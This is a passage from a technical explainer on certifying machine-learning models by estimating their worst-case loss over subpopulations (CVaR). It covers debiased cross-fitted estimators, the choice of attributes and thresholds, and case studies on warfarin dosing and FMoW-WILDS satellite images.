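The formula works because every choice of η gives an upper bound on W_α. For any subpopulation Q of size at least α,

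E_Q[μ(Z)] ≤ η + E_Q[(μ(Z) − η)₊] ≤ η + (1/α) E_P[(μ(Z) − η)₊].

The first inequality holds because counting negative differences as zero can only raise the average. The second holds because no kind of case is more than 1/α times as common in Q as in P. Both become equalities when Q is the worst subpopulation and η is its boundary, so that Q contains every case with μ(Z) above η and none with μ(Z) below it. This boundary is the (1 − α)-quantile of μ(Z), the value that separates the worst α-fraction from the rest.

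At α = 20%, the boundary in the example lies between 0.10 and 0.20. With η = 0.10, short non-English messages exceed it by 0.10 and long ones by 0.40. The average excess over all messages is therefore 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.035. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.175, and adding η gives 0.275, the same answer as before. Other values of η give the same bound or a higher one:

| η | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
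|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on W_0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.35 |

The bound at η = 0 is the average loss divided by α. It holds for any nonnegative loss, whatever the core attributes are. For example, knowing only that the average error is 0.11 is enough to conclude that no subgroup containing a fifth of the messages has an average error above 0.55.

### How to read the threshold α*

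If the company sets a limit on the error it will tolerate, the certificate threshold is

α* = inf{α : W_α ≤ tolerated loss}.

Suppose the limit is 0.25. The worst 20% of messages exceed it, with an error of 0.275. A slightly larger subpopulation has to include some long English messages, which bring the average down. For sizes between 20% and 50%,

W_α = [0.055 + 0.10 × (α − 0.20)] / α,

which equals 0.25 when α = 0.035/0.15, or about 23%.

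The certificate then guarantees an average error of at most 0.25 for every subpopulation that is defined by language and length and makes up at least 23% of messages. A smaller α* is better because the guarantee then covers smaller subpopulations. For every size below 23%, at least one subpopulation exceeds the limit, but others may not. For example, short non-English messages make up only 15% of messages, but their error rate of 0.20 is within the limit.

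The threshold α* can change a lot even when the average error barely changes. If the supplier cut the error on long non-English messages from 0.50 to 0.30, the average error would fall only from 0.11 to 0.10, but α* would fall from 23% to 10%.

The choice of limit can also change which of two models looks better. A second model might match the first on English messages but have an error of 0.30 on both non-English groups. With a limit of 0.25, its α* is 27%, so the first model looks better. With a limit of 0.30, the second model looks better, because none of its groups exceeds the limit and its α* is 0, while the first model's is 15%. Plotting W_α at many sizes, as Li and colleagues do, shows where the two models' curves cross.

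### Choosing the size and the limit

The size α sets the smallest group the guarantee covers, so it should reflect who needs to be covered. An evaluator can choose a round figure such as 20% or use the share of a known small group, as in the warfarin example. Li and colleagues relate their measure to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how well it serves the worst-off group.

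The amount of audit data limits this choice. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) notes that when a measure concentrates on the worst fraction α of n records, only about nα of them are informative. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that in the worst case, estimating CVaR to a given precision takes on the order of 1/α times as many examples as estimating an average (20 times at α = 5%). A hospital or company with few labeled cases may therefore be unable to obtain a guarantee for very small groups.

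The tolerated loss can be based on published results, the current standard of care or the performance of a model already in use. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) evaluated a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. They used records of 60,998 hospital stays and 91 attributes, including age, sex, other illnesses and the circumstances of admission. To set the tolerated loss, they trained a simpler model to stand in for an existing system.

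They measured performance as the chance that the model ranks a random patient who deteriorated above a random patient who did not. The model scored 0.986 on all patients, and the simpler model scored 0.944. On the patients with the highest expected loss, the model's score fell below 0.944 once the subset was about 10% of all patients or smaller, so α* was about 10%. At 5%, the score was 0.919.

This figure is only approximately comparable to the α* of Li and colleagues, because a ranking score depends on pairs of patients and is not an average of individual losses. The subset with the highest expected loss may therefore not have the lowest score. To get the exact guarantee, an evaluator has to state the limit in terms of the loss that defines μ(Z).

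When no reference level exists, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest choosing the subset size at which the loss inside the worst subset differs most from the loss outside it, relative to the spread of losses. This identifies a subset worth examining but does not show that the model is acceptable anywhere.

### Which attributes should define the groups?

The choice of core attributes can affect the result more than the choice of α. The same model, with the same errors on the same messages, gets very different results depending on what Z contains:

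| Core attributes Z | W_0.2 | W_0.05 | α* for a limit of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Length | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Language | 0.275 | 0.275 | 23% |
| Language and length | 0.275 | 0.50 | 23% |
| The full message and its correct topic | 0.55 | 1.00 | 44% |

When length is the only attribute, the model appears to pass at every size. Long messages have an error rate of 0.16 overall because the many English ones offset the failures in other languages. Adding an attribute never lowers W_α, since every subpopulation that the old attributes could define remains available. A low α* can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attributes are too coarse to reveal its failures, so α* is hard to interpret without a list of the attributes used.

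At the other extreme, if Z contains both the input and the label, it determines whether the model is right, so the conditional risk is 0 or 1 for every message. Mistakes make up 11% of messages, so the worst 20% consists of all the mistakes and another 9% that the model classified correctly, and its error rate is 0.11/0.2 = 0.55. Every model with an average error of 0.11 would get this result, so the evaluation provides no information beyond the average. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) draws the same distinction between the CVaR of individual losses and the CVaR of expected losses across subgroups. The CVaR of individual losses is the same whether the errors are scattered over many inputs or concentrated on one that the model consistently gets wrong.

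Including the whole input in Z, but not the label, is less extreme when chance affects the outcome. Two patients with identical records may need different doses of a drug, so the expected loss for such patients is an average over several possible outcomes. For broad protection, Li and colleagues used all the input features as Z in their warfarin test. In image recognition, the picture usually determines the label, so the worst subgroup would again be close to the set of mistakes.

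Useful choices lie between these extremes. They include attributes whose distribution could plausibly change once the model is in use, or across which unequal performance would be unacceptable. The attributes need not be inputs to the model. A hospital can define groups by race, for example, as long as the audit data record it. Subbaswamy and colleagues give an example of how adding attributes changes the possible subsets. If Z contains only age, race and sex, a subset of Black men under 30 keeps that group's usual mix of other illnesses. If Z also contains those illnesses, the subset could consist only of the men with sickle cell disease or type 1 diabetes.

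It can make sense to include labels in Z when the mix of outcomes may change. Li and colleagues tested models that classify satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, first defining groups by attributes such as location, year and cloud cover. Adding the correct land-use category to Z considerably raised the estimated worst-case loss for every model.

The evaluator doesn't need to divide continuous attributes into bands. Suppose the error rate rises linearly with a message's rank in length, from 0 for the shortest to 0.22 for the longest. The average is again 0.11, and the worst 20% are the longest fifth of messages, with an average error of 0.198. With several continuous attributes, the worst subpopulation is the set of all combinations of values whose conditional risk is above the cutoff, and this set can have any shape.

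Text can also define groups once a program turns it into numbers. For the satellite images, Li and colleagues put the name of each land-use category into short phrases and converted each phrase into a list of numbers using the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Categories with similar meanings get similar numbers, so an evaluator can detect errors that affect a family of related categories. The company could represent its customers' messages in the same way, but the more detail these numbers preserve, the closer Z comes to containing the full message.

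Sometimes an evaluator wants to hold some attributes fixed while others change. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, consider a diagnostic model that relies on a laboratory test that some hospitals order more often than others. When they let the whole mix of patients change, the worst 60% of cases had a very different age distribution from the full sample, so the result did not answer their question of how the model would perform on the same patients if only the doctors' test orders changed.

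Their solution is to take the same fraction of cases from every group whose share should stay fixed. In the message example, keeping the language mix fixed means taking the worst 20% of English messages and the worst 20% of the others. The resulting subpopulation contains only long messages, 80% of them in English, and its error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18. This is well below the unrestricted 0.275 because the share of non-English messages can't grow.

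A worst subpopulation can combine cases that have little in common except a high expected loss. It might include long messages in Finnish and short ones in Thai, although no single change in the company's business would bring in both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee can be too conservative when some attribute values are naturally closer together than others. The bound on W_α is still valid, but a company that rejects a model because of it may be guarding against a mix that would never occur.

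### Predicting the loss

In practice, nobody knows the conditional risk, because the audit data show only whether the model sorted each message correctly, not how often it fails on messages of that kind. The evaluator can compute an error rate for each of four large groups, but with 91 attributes, most combinations occur once or never. Averaging the highest 20% of the observed losses would not help, because that again selects the mistakes and gives 0.55.

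Li and colleagues therefore train a second model, h, to predict the frozen model's loss from the core attributes. Their basic procedure has three steps:

1. Split the audit data into two parts, S₁ and S₂. On S₁, choose h to minimize the average of (ℓ(θ(Xᵢ), Yᵢ) − h(Zᵢ))², the squared difference between the actual and predicted loss.
2. Use h to predict the loss for each case in S₂, and put these predictions into the dual formula: Ŵ_α = min over η of { η + (1/(α|S₂|)) Σ (h(Zᵢ) − η)₊ }, where |S₂| is the number of cases in S₂ and the sum runs over them.
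3. Swap the two parts, repeat the first two steps, and average the two estimates.

The first step uses squared error because the prediction that minimizes it is the mean. If one of five messages with identical attributes has a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0, the best single prediction for them is 0.2, which is their error rate. With 5,000 messages in S₂ and α = 20%, the second step amounts to averaging the 1,000 highest predictions.

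Any regression method can serve as h. Li and colleagues use XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The frozen model has to run only once on each audit case. All later computation uses a table of losses and attributes, so it takes no longer for a large neural network than for a small one.

To estimate α*, the evaluator repeats the second step at different sizes. Because W_α never rises as α grows, bisection finds the threshold quickly. With an error limit of 0.25, the search might start at 50%, where the error is 0.17, and move to 25%, where it is 0.24. Both are within the limit, but at 12.5% the error is 0.32, so the threshold lies between 12.5% and 25%. Each further trial halves that range.

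The estimate depends heavily on how well h predicts. The following calculations for the message example, which ignore sampling error, compare four versions of h:

| What h predicts | Mean squared error on new messages | W_0.2 | W_0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true error rate of each group | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| A single rate for all non-English messages, true rates for English | 0.091 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
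| A single rate for all messages | 0.098 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The loss of one random message from the same group in S₁ | 0.175 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The version that copies individual losses overstates the worst case even on fresh data, because its predictions are still all 0 or 1. An evaluator would easily reject it, since its squared error on new messages is twice that of the true rates. A small group that h has missed is much harder to notice, because using a single rate for all non-English messages raises the squared error by only 0.003. That change still almost halves the estimate of W_0.05.

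Methods that favor smooth predictions are prone to this second mistake. In their work on test orders, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that such methods can average away rare regions of high loss, so the evaluator underestimates the worst case for small subpopulations unless the dataset is large. Debiasing, a correction that compares the predictions with the losses observed in S₂, can remove part of the error, but it cannot recover a group that h does not distinguish from the cases around it.

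## How much can the estimate be trusted?

The three-step estimate of W_α treats the predictions of h as the true conditional risk, which nobody observes. Any error in h therefore passes into the estimate, and adding cases to the second step does not remove it.

In the message example, the four groups have true error rates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. A method that pulls its predictions toward the average might estimate these rates as 0.09, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The average prediction, 0.11, and the ranking of the groups are both correct. But the estimate of W_0.2 is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.175, well below the true value of 0.275.

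### The correction

The conference version of the method by Li and colleagues used this simple estimate. Their later version adds the debiasing correction, which follows from asking how the dual formula responds to a small error in h. The error also moves the best value of η, but this has no first-order effect, because the formula is flat in η at its minimum. What remains is the direct effect of the wrong predictions:

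W_α(h) − W_α(μ) ≈ E[τ(Z)(h(Z) − μ(Z))].

Here τ(Z) is 1/α for cases in the worst α-fraction and 0 for all others. The right-hand side still contains the unknown μ(Z). But μ(Z) is the average loss of cases with attributes Z, so putting the observed loss ℓ in its place leaves the expectation unchanged. The error is then −E[τ(Z)(ℓ − h(Z))], which an evaluator can estimate from cases that played no part in training h. Subtracting it gives the corrected estimate:

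ω̂ = min over η of { η + (1/(αn)) Σ (h(Zᵢ) − η)₊ } + (1/n) Σ τ̂(Zᵢ)(ℓᵢ − h(Zᵢ)).

The added term is the average amount by which observed losses exceed predicted ones in the region that h ranks worst. In the example, this excess is 0.05 on short non-English messages and 0.25 on long ones, so the average is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.10. Adding it raises the estimate from 0.175 to the correct 0.275.

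To use all the audit data, Li and colleagues combine the correction with cross-fitting, in which every case helps to train some versions of h but only a version that has not seen it evaluates it:

1. Split the n audit cases into K folds of equal size.
2. For each fold k, train a loss predictor h_k on the other K − 1 folds by minimizing squared error.
3. On those same K − 1 folds, find the cutoff q_k that separates the highest α-fraction of the predictions from the rest. Set τ_k(z) to 1/α if h_k(z) is at least q_k, and to 0 otherwise.
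4. On fold k, compute the corrected estimate ω̂_k and the variance σ̂_k² = (1/α²) Var((h_k(Z) − q_k)₊) + Var(τ_k(Z)(ℓ − h_k(Z))).
5. Average the K estimates to get ω̂, and the K variances to get σ̂².

The third step needs only attributes, so an evaluator can improve the cutoff with unlabeled cases, which usually cost little to collect. The 95% confidence interval is ω̂ ± 1.96σ̂/√n. A certificate needs only the one-sided 95% upper limit, ω̂ + 1.645σ̂/√n.

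### What the theory guarantees

The interval relies on a central limit theorem. Li and colleagues prove that as n grows, √n(ω̂ − W_α) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that σ̂² estimates. The main condition is that the largest error of h, over all attribute values, shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). At that rate, eight times as much data would halve the error. The final estimate's error shrinks at n^(−1/2), like that of an ordinary average, so h's error can shrink more slowly than the final estimate's.

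After the correction, h causes error only through the cases it puts on the wrong side of the cutoff. If h is off by at most e, the true risk of those cases is within 2e of the true cutoff. There are few such cases, and misplacing each one changes the average only a little, so the total error is proportional to e². If e shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), e² becomes negligible next to the sampling error.

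*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) proves that this weaker rate is enough for a closely related estimator. The paper studies the average effect of a policy on the people it serves worst, which is the same statistical problem with a treatment effect in place of a loss. Even the weaker rate is hard to achieve when there are many attributes. Theory ensures it, for example, when the function to be learned has more than d/2 derivatives, where d is the number of continuous attributes. An evaluator cannot confirm from one audit dataset that h meets either rate.

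The theorem also requires that many predictions not be tied at the cutoff. Such ties occur when Z contains only categories, as in the message example, where thousands of messages share one predicted error rate. In their work on test orders, Subbaswamy and colleagues break ties by adding a random number between 0 and ε to each prediction. This changes the worst-case loss by at most ε, which they set to 0.00001.

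A central limit theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit. Li and colleagues also prove two bounds that hold at any sample size for losses between 0 and B. Each applies to the estimate from one fold, with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The first is

|W_α − ω̂_k| ≤ (CB/α)(√r + √(K log(2/δ)/n)) + (2/α)‖μ̄ − μ‖.

C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, and r measures the complexity of the class of functions from which the evaluator selects h. μ̄ is the best function in that class, and ‖μ̄ − μ‖ is its root-mean-square distance from the true conditional risk. For deep networks, r is so large that the bound is useless. The second bound avoids it:

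|W_α − ω̂_k| ≤ (2/α)( √[Δ(h_k) − Δ(μ̄)]₊ + ‖μ̄ − μ‖ + CB(2K log(2/δ)/n)^(1/4) ).

Δ is the mean squared error on fold k. Li and colleagues call this bound dimension-free because neither the number of attributes nor the size of the loss predictor appears in it. Both still matter indirectly, since more attributes usually make the loss harder to predict. The bound uses the predictor's error on held-out cases instead of a worst-case measure of complexity.

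It is too loose to use at realistic sample sizes. Take α = 5%, five folds, 10,000 audit cases and 95% confidence, so that δ is 0.05/3, and set C to 1. The last term alone is then

(2/0.05) × (10 × log(120)/10,000)^(1/4) × B ≈ 10.5B,

or more than ten times the largest possible loss. Bringing it down to B, which is still uninformative, would take over 120 million cases. The prediction terms are also large. Using a single rate for all non-English messages, which raised the mean squared error by only 0.003 in the earlier example, adds about 2.3 to the bound on an error rate that can't exceed 1. In the first bound, the sampling term is 0.98B even before the complexity term. In practice, an evaluator has to rely on the asymptotic interval and accept that its coverage is approximate.

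Li and colleagues tested whether the estimate converges in a simulation where the true worst-case loss was known. Each simulated case had five normally distributed variables, and the rule that determined the label reversed for the 5% of cases where the first variable exceeded 1.645. A fixed linear classifier therefore performed very differently above and below that threshold. With the first variable as Z and α = 30%, the true worst-case loss was 0.647. They drew samples of 1,000, 2,000, and so on up to 256,000 cases, with 40 repetitions at each size. The estimates approached the true value as the samples grew.

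The test was easy, with a single attribute and a subpopulation six times as large as the group with the reversed rule. It used the simple two-stage estimate on one even split of the data, so it supports the consistency of that estimate but does not test the correction or how often the confidence interval contains the true value.

### Errors that favor the model

When h is poor, the corrected estimate errs in a predictable direction. Let R be the region, making up a share α of the population, that h ranks worst. With enough data, the first part of the estimate tends to the average prediction in R, and the correction tends to the average difference between loss and prediction there. The predictions cancel:

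E[h(Z) | R] + E[ℓ − h(Z) | R] = E[ℓ | R] = E[μ(Z) | R] ≤ W_α.

The inequality holds because R is itself a subpopulation of size α. The corrected estimate thus tends to the true average loss in the region the evaluator picked. If h selects the wrong region, the estimate is too low and the certificate overstates the model's robustness.

The following calculations for the message example ignore sampling error and break ties at random:

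| What h predicts | W_0.2, simple | W_0.2, corrected | W_0.05, simple | W_0.05, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rate of each group | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rates pulled toward the average | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One rate for all non-English messages | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| One rate for all messages | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The loss of one random message from the same group | 0.55 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

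The correction fully fixes the estimate in the second row, where h ranks the groups correctly. It does nothing in the third and fourth rows, because those predictions are right on average in the region they select. In the last row, the simple estimate at 20% was twice the true value, which would at least have made a buyer cautious. The corrected estimate is well below the true value and would meet a limit of 0.25 that the true value exceeds.

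Kallus proves the same one-sided result and presents it as a strength. A policy analyst who wants to show that a change harms some group can use a crude model of the effects, because the estimate can only understate the harm. Likewise, an evaluator can reject a model if the lower confidence limit of ω̂ is above the tolerated loss, however poor h may be. Approving a model requires showing that its worst-case loss is within the tolerated level, which depends on h having found the worst region.

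Li and colleagues concede that simple loss predictors may consistently underestimate losses. For one of their satellite-image models, the predicted losses fell well short of the most extreme observed ones. The two are not directly comparable, however, because individual losses naturally vary more than conditional averages.

An evaluator can check for this by training several kinds of loss predictor and using the highest corrected estimate. In large samples, each estimate tends to a value at or below W_α, so the highest is the closest. Sampling noise can push it too high, but overestimating the loss is the safer error. The evaluator can also compare the estimate with the observed loss of known groups that make up at least a share α of the data. In the third row of the table, the estimate of 0.275 for W_0.05 is too low, because long non-English messages make up 5% of the total and the model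 gets half of them wrong. A large correction also suggests that h predicts poorly, but a correction near zero doesn't mean that h predicts well, as the third and fourth rows show.

The average of the highest α-fraction of the observed losses is an upper bound on W_α, because adding attributes never lowers W_α. This bound does not involve h. Kallus proves the corresponding inequality for treatment effects. In the message example, the bound gives a threshold of 44%, while the true α* is 23%. A certificate for 44% or more would therefore be safe from errors in h, but one for anything between 23% and 44% depends on h having found the right messages. The two thresholds are closer when cases with the same attributes have similar losses.

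### A dispute over a similar estimator

Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed a corrected estimator of their own. When no attributes are held fixed, it differs from the one above only in the treatment of η. They estimate the cutoff η̂ on the other folds and insert it directly, without minimizing over η on the fold under evaluation:

η̂ + (1/(αn)) Σ (h(Zᵢ) − η̂)₊ + (1/(αn)) Σ 1{h(Zᵢ) ≥ η̂}(ℓᵢ − h(Zᵢ)).

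The symbol 1{·} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues object that this makes η̂ a second estimated quantity, so the formula has to be insensitive to errors in both h and η̂. They argue that the proof of this insensitivity is incorrect, the resulting theorem is wrong, and the estimator "does not appear debiased". They point out that the proof applies Danskin's theorem, a result about derivatives of optimized functions, to a formula that contains no optimization.

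Both sides draw on *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020), which proves the required insensitivity for a version that keeps the minimization. Namkoong also co-wrote the critique.

The objection about Danskin's theorem is fair, but a direct calculation still shows that small errors in η or h have no first-order effect on the formula's expected value, which is what debiasing requires. At the true conditional risk, raising η slightly changes that expected value at the rate 1 − P(μ(Z) ≥ η)/α. This rate is zero at the correct cutoff, where exactly a share α of cases lies above η. The proof by Subbaswamy and colleagues contains this cancellation. Small errors in h also cancel, because h enters the second and third terms with opposite signs.

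Kallus provides independent support with an estimator that has the same algebraic form and explicitly treats the cutoff as a separately estimated quantity. He proves that errors in the cutoff do not affect the estimate to first order and that the confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

The practical difference is small. With the same h and the same selected cases, the version by Subbaswamy and colleagues is never lower than the one by Li and colleagues, because a minimum over η cannot exceed the value at η̂. The gap is proportional to the square of the error in the cutoff. Subbaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

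### Choices made after seeing the results

The confidence interval is valid for one size α and one set of attributes Z that the evaluator fixed before looking at the losses. An evaluator who computes 95% intervals at 20 sizes and reports the most convenient one has weaker evidence. If the intervals were independent, all 20 would be correct 36% of the time. The groups overlap heavily, since the worst 5% of cases lies within the worst 10%, so the true probability is higher but still below 95%. The evaluator can correct for this by computing each interval at 99.75% confidence, which makes it about 54% wider. Kallus notes that accounting for how the estimates at different sizes vary together can give narrower simultaneous intervals.

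The threshold α* needs particular care because finding it involves a search over sizes. Li and colleagues estimate it from the uncorrected estimate, and their error bound for it is loose because the bounds above are loose. It is safer to fix a list of sizes in advance and test them from largest to smallest, stopping at the first size where the corrected estimate's one-sided 95% limit exceeds the tolerated loss. The last size that passed is the certified one. No adjustment for multiple tests is needed, because W_α never falls as α shrinks. The procedure can certify too small a size only if the model passes at the first size on the list where it truly fails, and the chance of that is at most about 5%.

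Widening the interval cannot correct for attributes chosen after seeing the results. If a supplier tried several sets of attributes and then reported the message classifier's results by length alone, the interval could contain the true W_α for length even though that value does not reveal the failure.

Kallus gives an example from a French experiment on counseling for unemployed people. Moving the service from private to public providers would have raised the share of people back in work within six months by an estimated 1.22 percentage points. Using a full set of background variables, Kallus found a subpopulation of 56% for whom the average effect was negative, at 90% confidence. There was no significant risk when the analysis used only four variables (age, dropping out of high school, African national origin and living in the Paris region).

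Cross-fitting does not protect the estimate if the evaluator chooses α, Z or the tolerated loss after seeing results from every fold. The evaluator can instead record these choices before running the model, or use one part of the audit data to make them and another to compute the certificate.

### The data needed for small groups

Precision falls quickly as α shrinks. For the earlier classifier, whose error rate rises steadily with message length from 0 to 0.22, 10,000 audit messages and an accurate h give 95% intervals of 0.198 ± 0.017 for the worst 20%, 0.214 ± 0.036 for the worst 5%, and 0.219 ± 0.081 for the worst 1%. The variance formula contains the factor 1/α², but only a share α of the cases contributes to it, so the variance grows roughly as 1/α. Estimating the worst 5% as precisely as the worst 20% therefore takes about four times as much data. A smaller α also leaves the loss predictor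 fewer examples from which to learn where the worst cases are.

Losses without an upper limit, such as the penalty for a confident wrong answer in many classifiers, can require much more data. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study the CVaR of losses observed directly, an easier problem than the evaluator's. For a fixed model whose losses have finite variance, their error bound is proportional to 1/(α√n). Keeping the same error bound while lowering α from 20% to 5% therefore takes 16 times as much data. If extreme losses are so common that only the average of ℓ^1.5 is finite, it takes 64 times as much. They also prove that when the task is to choose the best model from a class, no method can improve on these rates in the worst case.

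Comparisons between models are fragile for the same reason. Mulumudi and colleagues show that under such heavy-tailed losses, a single observation can reverse the apparent CVaR ranking of two models, even when their population CVaRs clearly differ. This is unlikely, but it remains possible however large the difference is.

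## Has this kind of evaluation picked the model that later held up?

To test whether W_α is a good guide to later performance, an evaluator has to choose a model using old data and then compare all the candidates on new data. Li and colleagues applied their estimator to two real problems, each a choice between models with similar average results, but only the second included later data.

### Warfarin doses

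The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients, and doctors have traditionally found it by trial and error. Li and colleagues used records of 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the dose this way. An earlier study had found that a linear model predicted doses better on average than neural networks and other complex methods, but it was still unclear whether the linear model made larger errors on small groups of patients.

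They compared linear regression, ridge regression (which adds a penalty on large parameters), random forests and XGBoost. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose. Z contained all the input features: demographics, genetic markers, medication history, existing conditions and the reason for treatment. Linear regression closely matched the other models at every size down to α = 5%, or about 240 patients. At that size, the models' losses were up to six times their averages. Because the loss squares the error, a sixfold loss means a typical error about 2.4 times as large.

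Li and colleagues regard this as a certificate for the linear model, but it is only comparative. They set no maximum acceptable loss, so the study yields no α*, and a doctor cannot tell from it whether the doses for the worst 5% would be safe. The worst-case and average comparisons favored the same model, so the study can't show which is the better guide for choosing one.

### Satellite images from later years

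The second problem uses FMoW-WILDS, which contains satellite images in 62 land-use categories. *WILDS* (2020) presents it as part of a benchmark of ten datasets on which real distribution shifts lower the performance of standard models. FMoW-WILDS has 76,863 training images and 11,483 validation images from 2002 to 2013, and 22,108 test images from 2016 to 2018.

Three of the four candidates were pretrained on ImageNet. DenseNet ERM and DPN-68 have different architectures and were trained in the ordinary way. DenseNet IRM was trained with invariant risk minimization, which penalizes a network when the best classifier for its internal features differs between domains, such as years.

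The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, starts from CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. Without further training, CLIP classified 19.3% of the validation images correctly. Full fine-tuning on the satellite images raised this to 70.2% but cost the model much of its robustness to shift. WiSE-FT averages the parameters of the two versions, θ₀ before fine-tuning and θ₁ after it:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁.

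*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports that this averaging raised accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet itself. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.4 because that gave the mixture about the same validation accuracy as the other candidates.

| | Validation accuracy | Later accuracy | Later accuracy, Africa | Validation loss | Later loss | Later loss, Africa |
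|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

An evaluator relying on average validation loss would have chosen DenseNet IRM, which later had the lowest accuracy overall and tied for the lowest in Africa. Worst-case evaluation with W_α on the same validation images favored CLIP WiSE-FT, by a margin that grew as α shrank, whether or not Z included the land-use category. CLIP WiSE-FT later had the highest accuracy both overall and in Africa.

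### Confidence or accuracy?

Average loss failed in this comparison partly by design. CLIP WiSE-FT originally had the lowest average validation loss of the four models, 1.6, so average loss would have picked it too. Li and colleagues removed this advantage by changing the model's temperature, a number that divides its scores before they become probabilities. Temperature changes how confident a model is but not which category it ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. They chose the temperature that raised the model's average loss to that of the worst rival.

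This adjustment also affects W_α. The loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct category. A model that gave all 62 categories equal probability would have a loss of log 62 ≈ 4.13 on every image, so its W_α would be 4.13 at every size. Raising the temperature moves a model toward equal probabilities and reduces the loss on its confident mistakes.

The figures suggest that this happened. In Africa, CLIP WiSE-FT got 62% of the later images wrong, yet its average loss was only 3.08. A lower temperature would have made the loss on those mistakes much higher. DenseNet ERM had a loss of 5.41 there, worse than the uniform guess, even though it classified a third of the images correctly, about 20 times the chance rate. Li and colleagues note that this model is overconfident when it is wrong.

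Some of the measured advantage may therefore reflect caution. Caution is valuable to someone who uses the probabilities but makes no difference to someone who sees only the top category. Two further comparisons, each between a CLIP mixture and an ImageNet-pretrained network of similar validation accuracy, help to separate the two:

| | Validation accuracy | Validation loss | W_0.10 | Later accuracy | Later loss |
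|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE, λ = 0.24 | 0.47 | 2.84 | 3.47 | 0.45 | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.48 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 0.40 | 3.36 |
| CLIP WiSE, λ = 0.27 | 0.51 | 3.07 | 3.54 | 0.48 | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 0.51 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 0.45 | 3.68 |

Within each pair, W_0.10 ranks the model with the better later accuracy higher. Unlike average validation loss, it also ranks all four models in the order of their later losses. Its ranking does not match the order of later accuracies, because it places ResNet-18 above VGG-11, even though VGG-11 was later 5 points more accurate. It would also rank the useless uniform guess above both.

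*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes a similar problem with perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. Across one model's training checkpoints, lower perplexity correlated with better classification on familiar data (r = −0.94). On unfamiliar data, the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities because the model had become more confident.

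An evaluator who cares about accuracy could instead estimate W_α from a loss that is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an incorrect one. Li and colleagues leave this to future work because such losses make the conditional risk harder to estimate. The evaluator could also set each candidate's temperature to minimize its average loss before comparing the candidates.

### Choosing a model and bounding its loss

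The three comparisons are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be, because they share one dataset and one shift, and all three winners are mixtures of the same two CLIP models. Li and colleagues included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had already found it robust on this dataset, so its success was not a blind prediction. They also left out the fully fine-tuned CLIP model, which someone choosing by validation accuracy would have preferred. Since the winners had much broader pretraining than the models they beat, the study does not show whether W_α can separate models with similar pretraining.

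Choosing the better model is also easier than bounding its later loss. A correct choice requires only that the candidates keep their order, and all of them can get much worse in the meantime. The regional accuracies of DenseNet ERM in *WILDS* show how far an audit of old images can be from later results:

| Accuracy in % | Asia | Europe | Africa | Americas | Oceania | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
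| 2002–2013 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 69.1 | 61.4 | 69.9 | 59.7 |
| 2016–2018 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 32.3 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 53.0 |

Of the five regions, Africa had the second-highest accuracy in the old data and by far the lowest in the new data. An audit of the old images with region as the only core attribute would have put the error rate at no more than about 42% for any mix of regions. The later error rate was 47% overall and 68% in Africa. Finer attributes would have given a higher bound, but the old images could not show how the model's errors within each group would change.

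When *WILDS* replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so the later images were not simply harder. Accuracy had fallen over time partly because many more of the later images from Africa showed residential buildings. The decline was gradual, with no sharp drop when a new satellite sensor came into use.

### Could robust training have been used instead?

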